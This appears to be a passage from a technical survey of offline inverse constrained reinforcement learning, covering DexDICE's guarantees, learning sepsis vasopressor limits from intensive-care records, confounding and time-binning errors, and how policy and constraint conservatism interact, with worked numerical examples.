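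$$\kappa>\kappa_0+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent safe pairs and $\kappa_0$ is the share of safe pairs that even a perfect classifier would score low. It also requires a classifier whose largest error is less than half the gap between clearly safe pairs and unsafe ones.

The trained policy differs from the policy in the theorem because DexDICE extracts it by weighted imitation as a Gaussian distribution over actions, which gives every action some probability, including those outside the support. The researchers acknowledge this and test a correction that moves each proposed action to a permitted one at run time. The correction reduces the mismatch substantially but can't remove it, because the robot may reach a state from which no permitted action exists.

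The theorem also assumes that every pair in the safe demonstrations is safe, but the benchmark's safe trajectories may have total costs of up to 80. The default $\kappa$ of 0.01 is also too small to meet the theorem's condition. If the 10 safe trajectories have 1,000 steps each and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term alone is 0.0136. Meeting the condition would take more than 18,000 independent pairs, and consecutive steps of one trajectory are not independent.

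The classifier doesn't separate the classes as cleanly as the theorem requires either. A cutoff that keeps 99% of safe pairs and no unsafe ones implies an AUC of at least 0.99. The paper reports the AUC for 11 tasks, where it ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Harmless steps inside unsafe trajectories may partly explain the shortfall. But if the scores of both classes follow normal curves of equal width, a cutoff that rejects 1% of safe pairs accepts half of the unsafe ones at an AUC of 0.95, and 97% at 0.64. The parameter $\kappa$ directly controls how much safe behaviour the learner throws away, but the amount of unsafe behaviour it keeps depends on the classifier.

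The evidence for DexDICE therefore comes from its experiments, which are fairly broad. They show average costs within a budget on most tasks, a weaker result than the zero violations in the theorem.

### Whether to recover a cost at all

SafeMIL, OSIL and preference-based inference produce a cost function, while SafeDICE and DexDICE learn a policy directly. Seo and colleagues argue for the direct approach because many cost functions explain the same demonstrations, so inferring one before optimising the policy adds an unnecessary, ill-posed step.

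The premise is correct, as the counts of forbidden sets showed, but DexDICE doesn't remove the ambiguity. The paper notes that the support constraint is equivalent to a hard constraint whose cost is zero on the safe expert's support and positive everywhere else. Of the constraints that fit the safe demonstrations, this one forbids the most, like the earlier constraint that banned everything except the expert's route. This is a reasonable and cautious choice for the task.

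In their survey, Liu and colleagues argue instead that an explicit constraint can carry over to other environments and helps explain why the expert acted as it did. A site manager can look at a map of forbidden cells and notice that the learner has banned a harmless corridor, but can't spot such a mistake in the weights of a policy network. An explicit cost also works with a new reward, as Yue and colleagues found when they changed the goals in their grids, whereas DexDICE needs new high-performing demonstrations for every new goal.

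An explicit cost isn't always easier to reuse, though. When a rule changes, such as when a city lowers its speed limit, DexDICE needs new safe demonstrations but can keep the fast ones. A cost learned from labels also transfers only as well as its labels allow. If it bans a whole motorway because of a few speeding drivers, every later task that uses it will have the same error.

For a single fixed task with good safe demonstrations, the direct approach avoids a difficult estimate and has done better in experiments so far. If someone has to approve the rule, or if the agent will face new goals, the cost function is worth recovering despite the ambiguity. DexDICE also allows a compromise, because its estimated safe support is a separate function that an engineer can save, plot and impose on another agent. This rule would be strict, however, because it would bar that agent from any route the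 cautious drivers happened not to take.

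## Inferring treatment limits from intensive-care records

Intensive-care units record thousands of expert decisions, and letting an untrained agent experiment on patients would be unacceptable. The usual test problem is sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. It can lower blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. An agent trained only to improve a health score may give far too much of a drug or change the dose too abruptly.

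The limits that keep doctors from giving unsafe treatment are hard to write down as a cost function. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) therefore infer them from treatment records. Unlike the earlier methods, their Constraint Transformer uses a cost that depends on the patient's whole treatment history. It uses a learned world model to generate unsafe behaviour to compare with the records.

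### Limits that depend on earlier doses

Suppose two patients have identical vital signs and both now receive norepinephrine at 0.9 µg per kg of body weight per minute, but one was previously on 0.8 and the other on 0.1. A cost $c(s,a)$ that depends only on the current state and dose is the same for both, although the second patient's dose has just risen ninefold.

Adding the previous dose to the state would fix this example. Other limits, such as a cap on the total fluid given in a day, depend on more of the patient's history, and the designer would have to guess in advance what the state should include. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences of a wrong guess in OVISS, a 2025 study that used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor. OVISS described each patient by 14 current variables, with no trends or earlier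 treatment decisions, so patients who needed different care could have the same state, a problem known as state aliasing.

The Constraint Transformer uses causal attention to decide which parts of the history matter. At each step $t$, the network computes a query vector $q_t$, and every step $i$ up to $t$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ that encode its observations and doses. In the standard form of attention, the summary of the history is

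$$h_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{ti}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. To detect an abrupt change, the network can learn to put its weight on the latest two doses. To detect excess fluid, it can spread the weight over the day. "Causal" here means only that a step can't draw on later ones. It doesn't mean that the network has learned what causes what.

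A further layer weights the steps, so that a few critical moments can dominate the total. In simplified form, the cost of a trajectory is

$$C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,c_\theta(s_{1:t},a_{1:t}).$$

A 72-hour record divided into four-hour steps has 18 steps. Suppose one dangerous step has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. With equal weights that add up to one, the total is about 0.06, while a weight of 0.5 on the dangerous step gives a total of 0.5.

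The survey by Liu and colleagues discusses costs of this general kind as trajectory-based constraints, and notes that a Transformer can predict a total cost that isn't a sum of step costs. Some of the earlier methods can't handle such costs because they use an occupancy distribution over states and doses, which discards their order. For example, the dose sequences 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 contain the same doses equally often, but the first has three abrupt changes and the second has one. A method that reweights single transitions, such as ICSDICE, can't distinguish these sequences unless the state includes the previous dose.

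### Simulating the treatment that doctors avoided

Doctors rarely give reckless doses, so their records can't supply the policy term of the ICRL gradient. Fang and colleagues get this term from a generative world model, trained on the records, that continues a patient's history with simulated doses and responses. Training then lowers the cost of the recorded treatment and raises the cost of the simulated sequences.

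As in the earlier methods, this contrast is evidence of a limit only if the experts were close to optimal, an assumption Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The model's predictions must also be reliable, and they are least likely to be reliable for doses that very few patients received.

### What counts as an unsafe dose

Fang and colleagues report that the Constraint Transformer identified unsafe states in several medical tasks, and that policies trained with it behaved unsafely less often and had lower estimated mortality. They use 0.75 µg/kg/min as the threshold for an excessive vasopressor dose.

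An engineer could bring the rate of "unsafe" doses to zero without inferring anything, simply by capping the dose at 0.75. A low rate therefore shows that the learned constraint agrees with the chosen threshold, which is encouraging if the threshold wasn't used in training. It can't show that doses become dangerous at that threshold.

The medical literature has no agreed dose at which that danger starts. *Outcome of patients with septic shock and high-dose vasopressor therapy*, which Fang and colleagues cite for their threshold, reports that studies have defined a high dose as anything from 0.5 to 2 µg/kg/min. Guidelines set no maximum for norepinephrine, and some patients need a high dose to keep their blood pressure up. Mortality at high doses has ranged from 80% to 100% in some studies, but those patients were in refractory shock, and many would probably have died on any dose.

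### When sicker patients get stronger treatment

Severity confounds the relationship between treatment and outcome because it influences both, so the two are associated even if the treatment does no harm. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, only severe cases receive the high dose.

| Patients | Dose | Number | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Low | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Severe | Low | 40 | 24 | 60% |
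| Severe | High | 160 | 80 | 50% |

Suppose that the two groups of severe patients are otherwise alike. The high dose then reduces their mortality from 60% to 50%. If the records omit severity, however, the high dose appears four times as deadly as the low dose, because an analyst sees 50% mortality with the high dose and 12% with the low dose (104 deaths among 840 patients).

This confounding can lead a constraint learner to opposite false rules, depending on the comparison it uses. If the learner treats survivors as experts and deaths as failures, it gives the high dose a cost, because that dose appears in 43% of the deaths and only 10% of the survivors. The learner could instead treat all the doctors as experts and compare them with a simulated reward-seeker in a world model trained on the same log. The model predicts better survival on the low dose, so the reward-seeker gives everyone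 the low dose, whereas the real doctors gave 16% of patients the high dose. The gradient raises the cost of actions that are more common in the simulation than in the log, so the low dose becomes more costly.

The evaluation can go wrong in the same way. Doctors never used the learned policy to treat patients, so its mortality rate has to be estimated from the records. One simple estimate is the mortality rate among patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Giving everyone the low dose would raise mortality from 18.4%, the rate in the whole log, to 20%, but the estimate for a policy that always recommends it is only 12%.

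Recording severity removes this error, because the analyst can compare severe patients with each other. But only 40 of them received the low dose, and the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of nearly 9. No mild patient received the high dose, because no doctor saw a reason to give it, so the analyst can't tell from the log whether it would harm them.

Real studies also show how hard it is to separate dose from severity. *Optimization of norepinephrine dosage for hemodynamic stability during ECMO support* examined patients in refractory shock on a machine that supports the heart and lungs. The high-dose group was sicker at the start, but even after adjustment for the main known differences, a higher dose predicted death within 30 days. The higher dose may have done harm, or the adjustment may have missed part of the severity. In *Effect of norepinephrine dosage on mortality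 in patients with septic shock*, 28-day mortality did not differ significantly between high and low doses, and the researchers thought patients needed the higher doses because they had stronger inflammation.

A limit may also be right for some patients and wrong for others. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus epinephrine in two intensive-care databases and found no significant overall difference in mortality. Among patients on less than 0.25 µg/kg/min at the start, estimated mortality with the combination was 11 percentage points lower in one database and 14 in the other, though the second estimate was very imprecise. The researchers treat this difference as a hypothesis to test.

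Researchers can calculate how strong a missing variable would have to be to fully account for a result. OVISS, which included more than 14,000 patients, projected lower mortality under its policy, with an odds ratio of 0.81. According to Murray and colleagues, a missing factor could account for the whole effect if it were associated with both vasopressin use and the outcome by a ratio of 1.46 each. The study didn't record which antibiotics patients received or whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control, and either could plausibly have associations that strong.

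### How four-hour intervals reverse cause and effect

Even perfectly accurate severity measurements can mislead if their timing is wrong. Researchers often convert irregular hospital records into fixed intervals. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) lists the work by Fang and colleagues among the sepsis studies that use four-hour intervals.

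Frost and colleagues examined insulin infusions in 12,238 intensive-care patients. When staff raised the insulin rate because blood sugar was too high, the median delay was 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same four-hour interval about 94% of the time, assuming the first is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval. A common procedure pairs each interval's treatment with the previous interval's measurements, to avoid using information from the future. When both events fall in the same interval, this makes the insulin increase appear to come before the high blood sugar. The researchers found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs of events, even with one-hour intervals. If a vasopressor log has the same problem, a dose increase made in response to a fall in blood pressure will seem to have caused the fall.

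Averaging also hides the abrupt changes that a history-dependent constraint should detect. If a nurse raises a dose from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through an interval, the averages for the previous, current and next intervals are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so one jump of 0.8 becomes two steps of 0.4. Using the maximum dose in each interval would preserve the jump, but would make a brief spike appear to last four hours.

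To measure the effect on treatment, Frost and colleagues trained three offline algorithms on data from a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. With four-hour intervals, every trained policy did worse than the one that generated the data, and performance fell by up to 60% compared with training on the original timings. The standard retrospective evaluation, run on the same intervals, predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The gaps between decisions were random in the simulator, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the effect may differ in real hospitals. None of the algorithms inferred a constraint, but a constraint would have to be inferred from the same distorted sequences.

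### Safe treatment policies since 2025

Much recent work on safe treatment sets limits by hand instead of inferring them. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) require an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kg per hour. They add a "guardian", a classifier that keeps the policy near combinations of patient state and treatment that the records cover. They tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database.

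The full method had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, against 6.32% for the doctors. Its underlying algorithm agreed with doctors on 55% of their decisions with the guardian and on almost none without it. However, adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%. All these figures come from historical data in four-hour intervals, so both of the problems above could affect them.

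Hand-written limits avoid the assumption that doctors are optimal, but researchers don't always choose the same limits. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced MedGym, which counts three things as violations: an oxygen saturation below 88%, blood lactate above 4 mmol/L, and a vasopressor dose above a set maximum. An oxygen saturation of 90% therefore violates Yan and colleagues' limit but not MedGym's. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) also bases its constraint on lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen.

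That study's reward combines a score for organ failure with a penalty for vasopressor use. If doctors hold doses down because they weigh side effects against benefits, a reward that includes the penalty can explain their restraint. Without the penalty, the doctors would appear to be giving up reward, and a constraint-learning algorithm may infer that higher doses are prohibited.

Other studies measure safety by similarity to the doctors. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how far a policy's doses deviate from the recorded ones and how well the policy agrees with doctors on extreme treatment, such as no treatment or very high doses. A policy that copied the doctors exactly, including their unnecessary habits, would score perfectly on both. In *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, a system for dosing anaesthetic drugs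 did not violate its hard safety limits, and the researchers call for a randomised trial with clinicians in the loop.

Such trials are still rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that only three tested their models prospectively on people, while 45 relied entirely on historical data.

### Finding out why doctors avoid a dose

Limits on vasopressin use can have little to do with safety. Guidelines suggest adding the drug once norepinephrine reaches about 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, doctors started it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37 µg/kg/min, while the OVISS policy favoured 0.20. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, note that practice varies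 widely because evidence for any threshold is lacking, and that some institutions restrict the drug because of its cost. A learner trained on records from those hospitals could wrongly treat the cost restriction as a safety limit.

Several explanations can leave the same gap in a log, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible reason | Clue in the records | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is unsafe | Complications follow it among equally sick patients | Known side effects, then a controlled comparison |
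| The drug is scarce or costly | Use changes with the hospital or its supplies | Pharmacy stock and purchasing rules |
| Doctors follow a habit | Use differs between teams with similar patients | Local protocols and the doctors' own reasons |
| The patients didn't need it | Doses rise with severity | Whether the log includes patients who would need it |

A clinician reviewing a learned limit should start with individual cases where the limit would have blocked treatment. The full notes may show that the dose was a response to an emergency, or that an infection was already out of control. The reviewer should also ask what the patient would have received instead, because a limit that prevents an excessive dose in one patient may block a necessary dose in another.

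Chart review can expose a bad rule, but measuring the effect of a dose requires treatment to vary independently of severity. Peltan and colleagues designed the VASSPR trial to do this for the vasopressin threshold. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch every month between starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until they reach 0.4. Random assignment decides which threshold each hospital uses first. Sick patients should therefore be about equally common under both thresholds, including patients whose severity isn't recorded in any database.

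The main outcome is death within 28 days. The researchers planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. Doctors may depart from the assigned threshold, but the analysis counts each patient under the original assignment. It therefore measures the effect of adopting a rule in a hospital, and a learned limit would need evidence of the same kind of effect.

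Both thresholds in the trial lie within normal practice. A similar trial could show that a learned limit is unnecessary if some doctors already exceed it and their patients do no worse. Such a trial would be much harder to justify for a dose that no doctor gives, and the log also contains the least information about such doses. Researchers would need other evidence that the dose might be safe, such as pharmacological studies, before giving it to patients.

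## Setting conservatism in the policy and in the constraint

Hospital records contain few of the doses that a learned limit would forbid, so an offline method has to limit how much it relies on its estimates of rare behaviour. Policy conservatism keeps an agent close to the logged data, and constraint conservatism makes the learned constraint forbid behaviour whose safety is unknown. More policy conservatism does not always make the final agent safer, because many offline methods use an estimated policy as evidence for the constraint. Too much caution in that policy can obscure that evidence and produce a weaker constraint.

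### How a penalty hides a forbidden route

In the four-route example, A earns 10, B earns 9, C earns 7 and D earns 5. Suppose the true rule closes A and B but leaves D open, and the expert always takes C. In the log, 5% of trips follow A, 80% follow C, 15% follow D and none follow B.

If we again treat the route as a single decision, reweighting with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives each route a new share $q_i$ that depends on its log share $p_i$ and its reward $r_i$:

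$$q_i\ \propto\ p_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

Kang derives the special case in which all the log shares are equal and $\beta=1$. For sequential decisions, *Oryx* (2025) gives a formula of the same form with the value $Q$ in place of the immediate reward.

Subtracting 7 from every reward changes nothing after normalisation and keeps the numbers small:

| Route | $p_i\,e^{(r_i-7)/\beta}$ with $\beta=1$ | New share | $p_i\,e^{(r_i-7)/\beta}$ with $\beta=10$ | New share |
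|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 × 20.09 = 1.004 | 55.0% | 0.05 × 1.350 = 0.067 | 6.8% |
| C | 0.80 × 1 = 0.800 | 43.8% | 0.80 × 1 = 0.800 | 80.8% |
| D | 0.15 × 0.135 = 0.020 | 1.1% | 0.15 × 0.819 = 0.123 | 12.4% |

With $\beta=1$, the average reward is $0.550\times10+0.438\times7+0.011\times5\approx8.63$. This exceeds the expert's 7, so the learner infers that A is forbidden. With $\beta=10$, the average is only 6.96, so the learner finds no improvement on the expert and fails to detect the constraint on A.

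The estimate beats the expert when the gain from A outweighs the loss from D, which means $3(0.05)e^{3/\beta}>2(0.15)e^{-2/\beta}$. This simplifies to $e^{5/\beta}>2$, or $\beta<7.2$. If the log had 1% A and 19% D, the limit would fall to about 2. The method can therefore detect a violation in one log and miss the same violation in another with the same $\beta$. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by 10 makes the same $\beta$ ten times weaker.

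In an example this small, an analyst could read A's reward directly from the log. The penalty matters more when no single trip covers all of a better route and the learner has to join parts of several trips.

### When too little caution invents a rule

Now suppose the log has 100 trips, and the 15 trips along D happened to fall on quiet days, so they average 8 instead of the true 5. Once the learner has forbidden A, D looks better than the expert's route, so the learner forbids D too.

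A larger $\beta$ doesn't prevent this mistake. With only C and D open, any mixture of an estimated 8 and a 7 averages more than 7. The estimated average is 7.34 with $\beta=1$ and 7.17 with $\beta=10$, so the learner closes D either way. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the log, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate of something in the log.

A penalty for uncertainty can correct it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration, which lowers each estimate by an amount that grows with the uncertainty about that state and action. A common choice is $k/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of times the log contains the action. With $k=5$, A's estimate falls from 10 to 7.76 and D's falls from 8 to 6.71, so only A beats the expert's 7 and the learner forbids only A. With $k=1$, both routes still beat the expert's and the learner forbids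 both. With $k=8$, neither route beats the expert's and the learner finds no constraint.

Any $k$ between about 3.9 and 6.7 gives the right answer here. However, if only one trip had followed A, detecting A would require $k<3$ and rejecting D would still require $k>3.9$, so no $k$ would do both.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that pessimism can also make the learner avoid a poorly covered region even if its true value is high. That is usually acceptable for a policy that will act in the world, but in constraint inference, a high-value region that experts avoided is the evidence the learner needs. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of scheduling, notes that a conservative learner with a narrow log may be unable to tell poor actions from ones that nobody tried. The conservative Q-learning penalty, which lowers the values of unlogged actions, would likewise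 keep the learner from discovering that B is attractive.

### Four combinations of caution

A permissive constraint forbids only what appears to beat the experts. A strict one also forbids whatever the experts never did (the unseen-is-unsafe rule). Either constraint can be combined with strong or weak caution in the policy, and each of the four combinations has a typical failure. The table assumes that inference and the final agent use the same policy settings, and that weak caution includes trusting the lucky estimate for D.

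| Policy caution | Constraint | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Permissive | The learner misses A, and the agent takes it about as often as the log does | Removing the constraint barely changes the policy |
| Strong | Strict | The constraint bans A, B and D, and the agent can only repeat C | Tests on the old task look perfect, but the agent has no route if C closes |
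| Weak | Permissive | The learner finds A but also bans D, and B stays open | Actual rewards fall short of estimates, and violations occur outside the log |
| Weak | Strict | Small errors carry the agent into unfamiliar states where the constraint forbids almost everything | Reward collapses, and new expert trips receive high costs |

A very cautious policy with a strict constraint is the hardest combination to recognise as a failure, because the agent does exactly what the expert did. A very cautious policy with a permissive constraint is more dangerous, because the agent may break the rule so rarely that nobody notices the constraint forbids nothing until someone reuses it with a less cautious policy.

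The conservatism of the constraint can be set separately from that of the policy. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method by Subramanian and colleagues in which the user chooses a confidence level and the learner aims for a constraint at least as strict as the true one. For each trajectory, the method estimates a probability distribution over how permissible it is, then uses a low percentile instead of the average. If that distribution were Beta(8, 2), with an average of 0.8, the learner would use 0.63 at 90% confidence. With ten times as much evidence and the same average, it would use about 0.75, so the constraint relaxes as demonstrations accumulate. By contrast, a fixed rule that treats anything unseen as unsafe relaxes only where experts go. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the confidence-based method needs online data.

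### Safe behaviour under a wrong constraint

Suppose the learner mistakenly forbids D instead of A. With $\beta=1$, the agent takes A on 56% of trips, and the mistake is obvious. With $\beta=10$, it takes A on only 7.8%. Someone who saw only that the agent was safe on 92% of trips might credit the constraint, although the agent would have been slightly safer without it.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with wrong rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, often replacing the true rewards with their negatives, random numbers or zeros. On several datasets for the one-legged Hopper, agents trained with wrong rewards did better than the policy that produced the data, and occasionally better than agents trained with the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of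 the wrong rewards encouraged this.

A grid with a key and some lava illustrates the cause. Recording stopped early whenever a trajectory touched the lava, whereas an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The algorithm was pessimistic about anything missing from the log, including whatever came after a recording stopped, so it favoured long trajectories, which avoided the lava and ended near the key. All three wrong rewards produced the same policy, which solved the task.

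Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem even if nobody gave it a constraint. Its implicit cost is

$$c_\mu(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the data distribution gives }(s,a)\text{ zero probability},\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a budget of zero. They call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Adding a learned cost $\hat c$ means that the agent avoids both what the log lacks and what $\hat c$ forbids. A count of violations measures the two together. If the log contains no violations, almost any $\hat c$ that leaves a logged route open will pass.

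The effect depends on the data and the algorithm. Every episode in the HalfCheetah datasets lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. On Hopper and Walker data from many different policies, these agents also did worse than agents trained with the true reward, because they could stay close to the logged behaviour in many ways, some of them bad. Conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the Walker.

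In a separate safety experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a true cost above zero and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The algorithms did about as well as the best specialised safe method for each task, although costs stayed high on tasks that involved moving in a circle. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Zhang and colleagues filter data in a similar way, but they use a learned constraint instead of the true costs. If a learned constraint misses A, those trips stay in the training data, and the survival instinct does not protect against them.

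Constraint inference and safe deployment therefore work best with different data. A learner such as ICSDICE can infer that experts refuse A only if A appears in the log, but a cautious policy is safest when A is absent from it. One solution is to infer the constraint from the full log, then train the final policy only on the data that the constraint permits.

### The empty-constraint control

To separate the effect of the reward from that of the data, Li and colleagues recommend testing every offline algorithm with wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also propose a score for how favourable a dataset is:

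$$\frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\{\hat J^\star-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\}} .$$

Here $\hat J^\star$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained with each wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents earns 80, the score is 5. If that agent earns 20, the score is 1.25. A high score means an algorithm can do well on the dataset without using the reward.

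Later work on learning rewards from preferences has adopted the idea. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the true reward with the same three wrong ones on each dataset, because a dataset on which wrong rewards do well can't be used to test a learned reward. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the survival instinct when discussing which datasets are suitable for evaluation.

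The equivalent for constraint learning is to train the same policy twice, once with the learned constraint and once with an empty one that permits everything. The log, algorithm, policy penalty, training time and random seeds should all stay the same. The difference in violations is then the constraint's own contribution:

| Constraint | Trips on A with $\beta=10$ | Trips on A with $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
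| Empty | 6.8% | 55.0% |
| Forbids A (correct) | 0% | 0% |
| Forbids D (wrong) | 7.8% | 55.7% |

The same correct constraint appears eight times as valuable with $\beta=1$. It is therefore worth running the control with at least one weak policy penalty, since the constraint has little effect when the penalty is strong. If the two policies choose the same actions throughout, the constraint has had no effect, and we can check this without knowing the true costs.

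A second control would forbid the same number of transitions as the filter does, but choose them at random. A filter changes both how much data the policy sees and which data it sees, and this control would separate the two effects.

Applying this to offline constraints is an inference from the work on rewards. The main robot comparison by Zhang and colleagues covers four methods, but none is the same policy trained with an empty constraint. Their maze results do show that a low violation rate can mean little by itself. In one maze, IQ-Learn, an imitation method with no explicit constraint, spent 0.1% of its time in the forbidden region, compared with 3.2% for a planner with the true map. But IQ-Learn reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points, and the planner from 19.

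### Caution that leaves a way back

Papadopoulos and Vouros ran something close to an empty-constraint control when they tested SafeQIL, an online method. They compared it with existing constraint-learning methods and with unconstrained agents on four simulated tasks. In one navigation task, the constraint learned by ICRL, the method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, did not make the agent any safer. ICRL had an average cost of 62.6, while PPO, its underlying algorithm, had a cost of 61.0 with the corresponding settings and no constraint.

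SafeQIL was designed to avoid the opposite problem, a constraint so strict that the agent can't do its task. The earlier method multiplies the permissibility of all the steps in a trajectory, so a long trajectory can be rated low even when every step is rated close to 1. For example, 100 steps rated 0.99 each give a product of 0.37.

SafeQIL instead evaluates each state. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state resembles the demonstrations, and the agent in effect learns from the reward

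$$R=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+(1-\phi(s))\log\phi(s).$$

In a familiar state, this is almost the same as the task reward. In a state with $\phi=0.2$ and a task reward of 1, it is $0.2+0.8\log0.2\approx-1.09$. The agent is penalised for being there but can still learn to return to familiar states. A further loss term enforces the earlier bound on the values of actions in unfamiliar states.

Each method received 40 human demonstrations per task. The table gives the average cost, followed by the average reward. SAC is SafeQIL's underlying algorithm without a constraint, and VICRL infers a probability distribution over constraints.

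| Task | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach goals | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 0 / 11.4 |
| Point, circle | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 0 / 24.3 |
| Car, press buttons | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 0 / 14.1 |
| Car, push a box | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 0 / 7.5 |

On the two car tasks, VICRL greatly lowered costs, but its reward collapsed, as one would expect from an overly strict constraint. SafeQIL lost less reward, but its reward was still negative on both tasks, and it was never as safe as the human demonstrators. The results cover only three random seeds, and on the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was larger than the mean.

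The evidence for the bound is also weak. Removing it on the first task lowered the cost from 34.2 to 29.0 and the reward from 5.3 to 4.3, and made the cost more variable. Papadopoulos and Vouros take the extra variation as a sign that the bound makes safety more consistent.

SafeQIL collects new rollouts throughout training, so these results don't show that it would work offline. A designer could replace the rollouts with the non-expert part of a log, but the agent would then learn how to return to safety only from states where someone in the log had done so. The classifier would also penalise harmless behaviour that happened to come only from non-experts.

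### Staying close to the expert instead of the log

A penalty for departing from the log treats good and bad logged behaviour alike. For example, according to *CEIL* (2023), the imitation method DemoDICE combines a penalty for differing from the expert with a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for differing from the log. For a one-step choice with $\alpha=1$, each route's new share is proportional to the square root of the product of its expert share and its log share.

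Suppose the expert takes C on 95% of trips and D on 5%. With the log above, the new policy takes D on 9% of trips. With a log that is 18% C and 80% D, it takes D on 33% of trips, although the expert hasn't changed. DexDICE's support constraint reduces this kind of shift toward the logged behaviour.

*Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (ICML 2026) introduced ReDICE, which avoids both this extra penalty and the strict coverage assumption. It mixes expert and imperfect data while keeping the original goal of matching the expert.

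A simple calculation shows why a mixture can help. If the expert visits a state-action pair that the supplementary log lacks, the ratio $\rho^E/\rho^O$ is infinite. Against an equal mixture of the two, the ratio is

$$\frac{\rho^E}{\tfrac12\rho^E+\tfrac12\rho^O}\le2 .$$

If the learner mixes the log into its own policy's distribution in the same proportion as into the expert's, the two mixtures are equal only when the policy's distribution equals the expert's. The log then stabilises the comparison, and the expert's distribution remains the target.

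ReDICE outperformed earlier methods on standard imitation benchmarks and a real maritime navigation task, especially with little expert data. These results support using it to train a final policy without an additional log penalty, but not to infer a constraint, because a policy that matches the expert gives the learner nothing to contrast with the expert. A mixture also can't provide information about B when neither dataset contains it.

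### Separate settings for inference and deployment

During inference, the learner asks what an agent would do for more reward, so the estimated policy has to depart from the expert. During deployment, the same departure could hurt someone. A single value of $\beta$ has to serve both purposes, whereas two values allow the following choices:

| $\beta$ for inference | Constraint found | $\beta$ for deployment | Trips on A | Average reward |
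|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 | 6.8% | 6.96 |
| 10 | None | 1 | 55.0% | 8.63 |
| 1 | Forbids A | 10 | 0% | 6.73 |
| 1 | Forbids A | 1 | 0% | 6.95 |

The worst choice is to be more cautious during inference than during deployment, because the deployed agent then finds the route that the learner missed. A sensible rule is to make $\beta$ for inference no larger than $\beta$ for deployment. In the one-step problem, this follows from the formula for $q_i$. The derivative of average reward with respect to $1/\beta$ is the variance of reward under $q$, which can't be negative. So if the deployed policy, without a constraint, would earn more reward on average than the expert, an inference policy with a smaller $\beta$ would too, given the same reward estimates.

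In this example, caution during deployment lowers reward by 0.22 when the estimates are correct, but it helps when they are wrong. If the constraint forbids only A but the deployed policy relies on the lucky estimate of 8 for D, the agent actually earns 6.32 with $\beta=1$ and 6.66 with $\beta=10$.

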